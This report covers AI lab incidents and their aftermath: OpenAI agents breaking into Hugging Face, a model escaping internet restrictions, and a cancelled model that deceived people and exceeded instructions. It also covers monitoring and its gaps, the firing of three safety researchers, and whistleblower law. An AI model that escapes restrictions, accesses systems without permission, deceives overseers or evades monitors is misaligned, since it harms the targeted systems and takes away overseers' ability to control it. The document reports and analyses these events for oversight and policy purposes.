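Federal agencies mostly offered reassurance. The SEC said the agents had accessed "no nonpublic information", and the Education Department found no evidence of any effect on its website. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A criminal case would have been difficult, since federal hacking law generally punishes intentional access and OpenAI says no person intended the break-ins.

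### Two pauses and a cancelled model

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity and, by 25 July, had stopped training it and all models derived from it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The public learned about this pause on 18 August. B360 Nepal reported that training had resumed under tighter controls, though much of the work on the next major model, Astra, was still suspended.

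Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI delayed its release because of its hacking ability, and a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced the delay on 7 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, limiting its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in late August.

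Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Like OpenAI, it told the public afterwards, so outsiders could not question the terms of the pause while it lasted.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. Five days later OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The research model would never resume training, and OpenAI planned to start a new one from an earlier point, with better training to keep it acting as its makers intend (alignment).

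On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done badly on alignment tests. It deceived people more than earlier models did and was more likely to exceed its instructions.

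Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. That would be hard to change because only OpenAI had the test results, and SB 53 did not oblige it to publish even a summary for a model it never released. If OpenAI had decided to launch GPT-6.1 Astra despite the results, a regulator would have needed a right to see them before overruling the decision.

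The House Democrats had asked OpenAI to keep the second pause in place until independent oversight existed, but OpenAI did not. Their letter of 29 October still described the pause as in force, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. It must have tested that model before selling it, and customers can run it with tools. OpenAI must therefore have ended the pause, or at least narrowed it, within the seven weeks after 25 September. It does not appear to have announced a date. The only condition for ending the pause was OpenAI's own confidence, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had been met.

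### Monitoring since July

OpenAI now uses its reasoning monitors on far more of its internal work. By late August it required them for all evaluations and reinforcement learning involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the Astra models, the requirement also covered any other internal use with tools. The company also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

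The escape on 20 September was an early test of these changes. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. In the spring, by contrast, agents had been exchanging messages for about two weeks before an internal team noticed. But in September an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was one of the most severe alerts, staff took about five times as long as the new rule allowed.

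METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal monitoring, as it stood in July, had gaps that would have let agents avoid it. At the end of that month, OpenAI said it had replayed the Hugging Face break-in and its newer monitors had flagged the activity more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests the monitors could catch a repeat of the same incident, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind, because OpenAI already knew what it was looking for.

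### Why OpenAI acted

Most of the formal pressure came too late to explain OpenAI's decisions. The company had shut down the research model and delayed Astra before House Democrats sent their letters. It announced the second pause three days before Florida's request to the court and several weeks before California sued. In August, more than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to three AI companies asking them to pause, but the first shutdowns had already happened.

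OpenAI may still have acted because it expected legal trouble. It brought in outside lawyers early, and the security experts who helped investigate, including CrowdStrike, worked for those lawyers. But slowing down also carried legal risk. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break competition law. A company that pauses alone runs less of that risk but may fall behind its rivals.

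There is less direct evidence about customers and investors. OpenAI was evidently concerned about customers' reactions, since it repeatedly stressed that the Hugging Face incident had not affected their data or its products. Investors had reasons to dislike both another scandal and a long delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that market pressure would partly determine how long the new caution lasted, and noted that several senior safety staff had recently left. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign and that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, whether or not they are forced to.

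OpenAI changed its explanation for the new safeguards. On 18 August it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune (2026) reported. It pointed instead to its safety framework, which committed it to pausing development when a model presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it had decided that Astra presented one. Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards because of the incident and, separately, because of Astra. The later explanation is more convincing because the new rules on monitoring tests and stopping runs closely match the failures in July, and a company worried only about Astra would have had less reason to write them.

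OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that the company was alarmed by its models. No outsider had the test results, no law is known to have required the decision, and OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Bad publicity may have contributed, since launching a deceptive model days after a second pause would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI could have avoided that embarrassment by delaying the launch for a month without telling anyone why.

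Employees' concerns had achieved much less in the spring, when some already knew that agents were escaping and others were asking for better monitoring. By late July, Hugging Face had suffered a break-in and disclosed it within days, so it is hard to separate the effects of the damage from those of the publicity. The Medicare incident might help separate them, because it happened in June and stayed out of the news until September, but the comparison would require knowing when OpenAI's managers first learned about it and what they did before Albanese told the public.

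## OpenAI employees who raised safety concerns in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's staff knew about the escaping agents and the missing monitors before any outsider did. Whether employees disclose such knowledge depends partly on what they risk by speaking up. In 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their shares if they spoke up, but the company withdrew that threat within a week of the press exposing it. In 2026, three safety researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information, and OpenAI has defended its decision.

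### Exit agreements tied to shares

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over several years. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose equity that had already vested, often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in spring 2024, refused to sign. He told the New York Times that he had stood to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

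Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms OpenAI set for departing employees on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it to, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise in return.

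OpenAI dropped the clause in six days, without a lawsuit or a hearing. Vox had the documents, so the company could not deny the terms, and readers needed no technical knowledge to see why the terms were unfair. OpenAI was also competing for researchers who would have read the story. Above all, it lost very little by giving up a clause it said it had never used.

Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI later that summer. One letter, posted on the website of Sen. Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, included questions about the company's retaliation policy and who received reports made through its channels. Warren and Trahan, two Massachusetts Democrats, asked about whistleblower protections to learn "whether federal intervention may be necessary". The company had already withdrawn the threat to people's shares, so neither letter can have caused that change.

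The change seems to have lasted. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 criticised it publicly within about a week, and none mentioned a threat to their equity. This is weak evidence, because they may not have signed any exit agreement.

### The four requests of the "Right to Warn" letter

Less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from non-disparagement agreements, Kokotajlo and others published the "Right to Warn" letter, which made four requests of AI companies. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* describes the requests, which companies have met unevenly.

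| Request | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks | Largely met at OpenAI, by the release of May 2024 |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: OpenAI has a hotline, and California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but neither leads to an independent body |
| A culture in which staff can raise concerns with outsiders, while protecting trade secrets | Disputed at OpenAI since the 2026 dismissals |
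| No retaliation against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No frontier developer appears to have promised this |

OpenAI replied in 2024 that staff could already use its hotline, ask the board questions or go to leaders' office hours, and that it had to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors. The need for protection is a reasonable objection to the last request in the table, which would let employees decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. An employee who judged wrongly could reveal valuable or dangerous secrets.

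Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gave the company credit for changing its exit agreements. But he said employees might still fear retaliation "such as being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

OpenAI had already had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers months earlier. He also said the company had told him that he would have received only a warning if not for a memo he wrote about its poor security, which had reached the board. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. Outsiders never saw enough evidence to decide who was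 right.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 all worked on safety. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

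The dispute seems to have begun on 1 September, when The Information reported that Astra used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says the security team called in all three researchers that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

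The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers replied a week later with an open letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 9 October, OpenAI repeated its accusation and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" but did not say what any of the researchers had done.

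The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for their firing. Korbak said the company told him orally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email.

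In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend each of these actions separately. They write that Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still inventing its rules for the investigation. Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

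These are three separate cases. Wang's account of the email, if true, would not clear Balesni, and proof that Balesni shared too much would not justify dismissing Korbak.

### What the phones can prove

The most specific evidence against the three researchers comes from the phone checks. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages after a fixed time. OpenAI suspected the three of giving him details of its model designs.

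Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak because many people use them for ordinary privacy, and safety researchers may be especially likely to. Suppose OpenAI thought there was a 20% chance that a particular researcher was a leaker, and that 90% of leakers and 60% of innocent researchers use the setting. Finding it on that researcher's phone would raise the chance only to about 27%. Using the setting could still have broken a company rule on keeping work messages, but that would be a different offence from leaking.

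The researchers also can't use the deleted messages to prove their innocence. They say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Presumably they mean without permission, since Korbak could hardly have done his job without telling METR things the public did not know.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI dismiss the three around 1 October? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
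| Did they break rules on sensitive information? | Yes, several "clear policies" | No, they followed the norms of the time | Disputed |
| Did Korbak lose his job over his contact with METR? | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | Yes, according to what OpenAI told him | Disputed |
| Did Wang open an executive's email? | No public details | Yes, by accident | Wang admits opening it; OpenAI's evidence is unknown |
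| Were they The Information's source? | No public accusation | No | Unknown |
| What did they tell Greenblatt? | No public details | Nothing confidential | Unknown |

Much of the dispute may be about which rules applied. OpenAI cites its policies, while the researchers mostly cite norms and the support of senior colleagues. A researcher could follow the safety team's normal practice and still break a written rule that nobody had enforced. Both sides could then be describing the facts accurately but disagree about whether dismissal was fair. OpenAI could help outsiders judge this by publishing the rules, even if it kept the evidence about each person private.

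### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They wanted to know whether anyone else had lost a job for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

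No reply appears to have become public by early December. OpenAI may have answered privately, but it had been slow to answer Casar before. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Casar's first letter about the break-ins, which OpenAI answered a week late. In the press release *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), he complained that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's reply was transparent enough.

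OpenAI risked little by missing the deadline, because Casar's group still had no power to compel an answer. The letter was symbolic action, but its questions were specific enough for a Democratic committee chair to reuse in a subpoena from January onward. Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrats on the energy and commerce, science, and judiciary committees, sent Altman a separate letter dated 27 October, according to Targeted News Service. They would normally become the chairs of those committees.

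The lawmakers may also have conceded too much. They described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. OpenAI suspected something close to this, and the researchers deny it. Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their jobs with their managers' knowledge, and do not claim to have exposed a secret in the public interest. The distinction could matter in court, because a law that protects people who report dangers may not cover ordinary conversations with an evaluator.

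October's news reports do not mention a lawsuit or an official complaint by any of the three, though an employee can complain to a regulator privately. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November was about the break-ins, not the dismissals.

### Whether the dismissals silenced other staff

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Wang, the message to staff was that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The three have a personal interest in this claim, but they also know many people at OpenAI. The fear is plausible even if OpenAI is right about what the three did.

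Punishing leaks does harm when it also discourages conversations that the company permits or says it wants. Employees can avoid doing what the three did if they know exactly what it was, but those who know only that talking to METR came up in one of the dismissals may decide not to return METR's calls.

How much this matters depends on how many people know about a problem. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, and the dismissals cut this to 5%. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one of them speaks up falls from 88% to 64%. If only three know, it falls from 27% to 14%. Problems known only to a small team are therefore the most likely to stay hidden, and they are also the ones outsiders are least likely to find.

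The effect is hard to observe, because employees may stay quiet whether they are frightened or satisfied. Axios published the most relevant evidence on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described fears about models that the two companies had built but not released. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) summarises the report. Testers had found the models difficult or impossible to control. Some staff wanted training to stop completely, while others thought the companies could control the models. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to "trick us successfully".

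Staff may be afraid even though many people were still talking to a reporter eight weeks after the dismissals, since sources who feel safe usually have less need for anonymity. If employees stopped raising concerns in meetings and took them to Axios instead, the dismissals would have increased anonymous talk to the press while reducing candour inside the company.

The report doesn't prove that staff are afraid either. People gave journalists anonymous accounts of OpenAI long before October 2026, and anyone might want anonymity when discussing a secret product. The sources also came from two companies, only one of which had dismissed the three researchers. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes Axios as describing the sources as "familiar with the internal debates", so some may not even have been employees. Measuring the effect of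 the dismissals would require knowing how many people at OpenAI would have talked to Axios without them.

OpenAI has better evidence than any journalist. It could compare how many safety concerns staff raised under their own names before and after 1 October, or let an outside body run an anonymous survey. Public petitions may offer a rough check. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees had signed one called Pacing the Frontier. If far fewer signed a similar petition, that might suggest staff had become more cautious.

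Staff concerns may have had more effect at Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. This came six days after the Axios report, but Dario Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. Employees' arguments inside the company could have contributed to the delay without press coverage.

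### Candid staff and real secrets

External evaluators depend heavily on the people they evaluate. They can ask for a test log only if they know it exists. An employee who had told the Hugging Face reviewers about the May sightings, for example, would have helped them more than another thousand pages about the week in July they were examining. Employees also know which monitors often fail and which results surprised the people who ran the tests. They are unlikely to volunteer this information if any remark could later count as a leak.

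Companies nevertheless have real secrets. A rival who learned how Astra works could save months of research, and a hostile government could use a stolen design without any of OpenAI's safeguards. A few weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Nobody has connected the three researchers with that case, but the arrest helps explain why the company was searching hard for leaks.

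The two needs are difficult to separate in Astra's case. The design that OpenAI wanted to protect was reportedly also what made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator could learn how much harder without knowing the design, but might need its details to judge whether the problem would get worse in the next model. Under a rule that staff may discuss safety but not trade secrets, Balesni still would not know what to do about a fact that is both a safety concern and a trade secret.

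In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) see the dismissals as proof that self-policing fails. Their Fortune article is advocacy, and they have either worked in a frontier lab or help whistleblowers in AI companies. They point out that Altman had called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September, and that OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after signing the White House accord, which asks for an external auditor. In their view, OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly sharing it.

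This overstates what outsiders know. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, and a company can give an evaluator wide access while still deciding which employees may hand over which documents. The article is more convincing about who controls the evidence. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) likewise argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI wrote the rules on sensitive information, investigated the alleged breaches, decided the punishment and chose what to publish, so nobody outside the company can confirm whether it was fair at every stage.

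The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to reduce METR's access. METR published a critical report on OpenAI's monitoring three weeks later, so its relationship with OpenAI had not broken down completely. But the report covered July, so it gives little evidence of what OpenAI's staff would tell METR now.

Clearer procedures would help both OpenAI and its employees. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company could give evaluators a recorded channel, bind them to confidentiality, and name someone outside the research teams who must decide within a day or two whether staff can share a disputed detail. Korbak would then have had permission or a refusal in writing, and OpenAI would have had a record of what he told METR. This would work less well if the evaluator depended on OpenAI for income, or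 if the employee's complaint was about the decision-maker.

When journalists ask the accord's six signatories about their new auditors, they could also ask whether the auditors may interview staff without a manager present, and whether employees can lose their jobs for what they say there.

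## What whistleblower laws and internal hotlines achieve

Whistleblower laws are meant to make it safer for employees to report what they see as serious risks at an AI company, and internal hotlines are meant to make it easier. Evidence from other industries suggests that both can help expose wrongdoing. They help less with AI safety, because much of the conduct that worries employees is legal, and the officials who receive a report may have no power to act on it.

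### An insider's choice

In the first section's example, a company's own tests show that its next model will help a novice break into hospital computers. Suppose an engineer there has seen the result and thinks releasing the model is a mistake. She first has to judge how much she knows, since another team may have added a safeguard after the test. She then has to choose whom to tell. Her manager can act quickly but may have approved the release. A regulator is more independent but may not understand the test. A journalist can inform the public but cannot stop the release.

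An employee who raises concerns could lose her job, her unvested shares and her standing in a small industry, and the company might sue her for revealing secrets. She might also change nothing, as when OpenAI executives set aside two employees' warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

A crude condition, similar to the one for companies, separates the parts of her decision. Reporting makes sense for her if

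chance of changing the decision × value of that change to her + any reward > chance of retaliation × (loss from retaliation − expected compensation).

Suppose retaliation would cost an employee $2 million, mostly in shares, and she thinks it is 40% likely. Her expected loss is $800,000. If her report has a 2% chance of stopping a release, she should make it only if stopping the release is worth at least $40 million to her. A law that gave her a 50% chance of recovering $1 million would lower that figure to $30 million. If an official had the power to block the release, and this raised her chance of success to 10%, the figure would fall to $8 million even without compensation.

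Few people decide this way, and some will report a danger even if they suffer for it. But in this example, an official's power to act matters much more than compensation.

### Evidence from fraud and workplace safety

Employees expose more corporate fraud than either auditors or the SEC, the main American securities regulator. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case and credited whoever set off the exposure. In the Enron case, they credited a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

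In about 30% of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, because some may have secretly tipped off the journalists who got the credit.

Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This applies most often in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Health care also had a lower share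 of frivolous suits, which is some evidence against the worry that rewards attract false accusations.

The study found 27 employee whistleblowers, about 17 of whom gave their names. About 14 of those named (82%) said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees who expected even worse treatment probably never spoke up, so the average harm from reporting may be greater than it was in these cases.

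Legal protection had no visible effect in the same data. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees who reported fraud at listed companies and required those companies to provide an anonymous channel to the board's audit committee. The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. However, the data end two years after the act, and employees' share could have fallen because others exposed more fraud. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period.

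There is better evidence that employees report more when retaliation costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that the extra complaints had merit. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, so fear had probably been keeping employees from filing valid complaints.

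Internal hotlines also seem useful. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) suggests this is because a high number of reports is a sign that managers are trying to find problems early. Few reports may mean that employees don't trust the hotline. But the finding is a correlation, and well-run companies might both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue.

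### Why AI safety differs from fraud

The evidence on rewards comes from cases where there is money to recover. For example, when a company bills the government for imaginary patients, it owes the money back and the whistleblower can take a share. But a company that releases a dangerous model may not owe anyone money. The New York City bill has the same limit because it would pay whistleblowers from penalties.

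An accusation of fraud is easier to check than a warning about an AI model, because fraud has usually left records, while the warning is partly a forecast. Two competent engineers can look at the same test and disagree about whether criminals will use the model, and executives can reply that they considered the concern and judged the risk acceptable. The warning must also arrive before the release to do much good, whereas a government can recover stolen money years later.

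It is less clear whether retaliation deters AI staff more or less than other workers. Higher unemployment benefits help someone who loses an ordinary wage, but hardly help an engineer who would lose $2 million in unvested shares. However, a good AI engineer can usually find another well-paid job, unless employers warn each other about whistleblowers.

Insiders are more important in AI than in corporate fraud because the most dangerous abilities of an unreleased model may leave no evidence outside the developer. Dyck and colleagues found that access to inside information raised the chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points, but the effect disappeared when they gave larger frauds more weight, apparently because the biggest frauds left enough evidence for journalists and others to find.

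### Dangers that break no law

The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter complained that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on lawbreaking. It protects an employee who reports accounting fraud, but not one who reports a dangerous model that the company can legally sell. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body.

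Whistleblower laws can protect people who report dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, and New York gives private employees similar protection. California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of lawbreaking and leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models.

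Trade-secret law has the same gap. Federal law gives immunity to someone who discloses a company's trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gives an official confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law therefore can't rely on that immunity.

Three newer measures deal with AI companies more directly.

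| | SB 53 (California) | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force | A bill in Congress |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only when they report lawbreaking | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
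| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages and legal fees, plus a fine of up to $10,000 per violation | Set by each country; the employer must justify its treatment of the employee | The job back, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees |

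#### California's SB 53

The whistleblower clauses in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) give employees a fairly strong position in court. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps because motives are hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and an outsider can't tell who is right.

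Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except those the report accuses. This could stop middle managers from burying a warning, but a serious incident can develop between quarterly updates. OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and the agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months later.

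The clauses are weaker in defining who is protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, argues that this wording could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who isn't sure of being covered may choose not to report.

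LawAI also points out that nothing clearly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The $10,000 fine for retaliation is a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. A retaliation suit could cost the company far more, but the employee has to bring it.

#### The European channel

An EU directive requires organisations with at least 50 staff to have an internal reporting channel, as U4, an anti-corruption research centre, explains. Since August 2026 the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. They can report to their company, a national authority or the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous online reporting tool in November 2025. Unlike the American measures, the directive protects some people who go public, for example if the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent.

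The directive covers only breaches of law, but this restriction matters less than the similar one in America, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A release that an employee considers dangerous may therefore itself be a breach. The bigger problem is that an engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool but would probably struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer in an American court.

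#### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill much of the gap. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a report to qualify, covers contractors and lets staff report directly to any member of Congress. An employee could complain to the Labor Department and request a jury trial if the department had not decided within 180 days. The company could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first. It is unclear whether the bill's double back pay would include unvested shares, which can be worth more to AI staff than their salary.

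Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate referred it to a committee the same day, and it had gone no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Because Congress has to pass that bill, the amendment is better evidence that they want a law than another press release would be. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. None of the three proposals had become law by early December.

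### A worked example

Suppose the hospital engineer works on a large developer's safety team in San Francisco, so SB 53 covers her. Her company has run every test it promised, described the results truthfully and broken no law. She has good reason to believe that criminals will use the model to shut down hospital computers, and that 200 patients could die in one attack.

SB 53 does not protect her if she reports this, even though the deaths would be about four times its threshold. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision so, as LawAI notes, an attack directed by a person doesn't count, however large. If she instead expected the model to attack hospitals on its own, SB 53 would protect her.

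| Whom she tells | SB 53, if criminals direct the attack | SB 53, if the model acts alone | The federal bill, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | No protection | Protected | Protected |
| California's attorney general | No protection | Protected | Protected |
| A federal regulator | No protection | Protected | Protected |
| A member of Congress | No protection | Unclear | Protected |
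| An outside safety group | No protection | No protection | Probably no protection |
| A journalist | No protection | No protection | No protection |

SB 53 would not protect her even for telling her manager about the criminals, though few companies would dismiss anyone for that alone. If she did the same job in New York, state law would probably protect her for telling a supervisor or a public body. The row on outside groups matters because OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 were partly about contact with such groups.

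Her position would be stronger if the company's safety framework ruled out releasing such a model. The release would then violate SB 53, and any employee could report it to the attorney general. A company that makes its framework vaguer therefore leaves its staff with fewer violations to report.

Protecting a whistleblower does not ensure that anyone will act on her warning. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change course. SB 53 therefore reduces the engineer's risk in reporting but does little to help her stop the release.

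AIWI (2026), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, wants Congress to protect people who go public after other channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would give the engineer a way to pressure a company when no official can stop it. Employees could still reveal dangerous secrets by mistake, but Congress could reduce that risk by protecting only the release of information the public needs to know and excluding instructions for misuse.

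### What companies publish about their hotlines

In 2025 AIWI launched a campaign for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with support from more than 30 organisations and experts. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers. Its undated table, which was online in June 2026, lists only OpenAI as having published its policy. OpenAI did so before the campaign, after the scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed only that they had a policy. On this evidence, the campaign had not persuaded any of these five to publish in its first year, though the table may omit policies published later.

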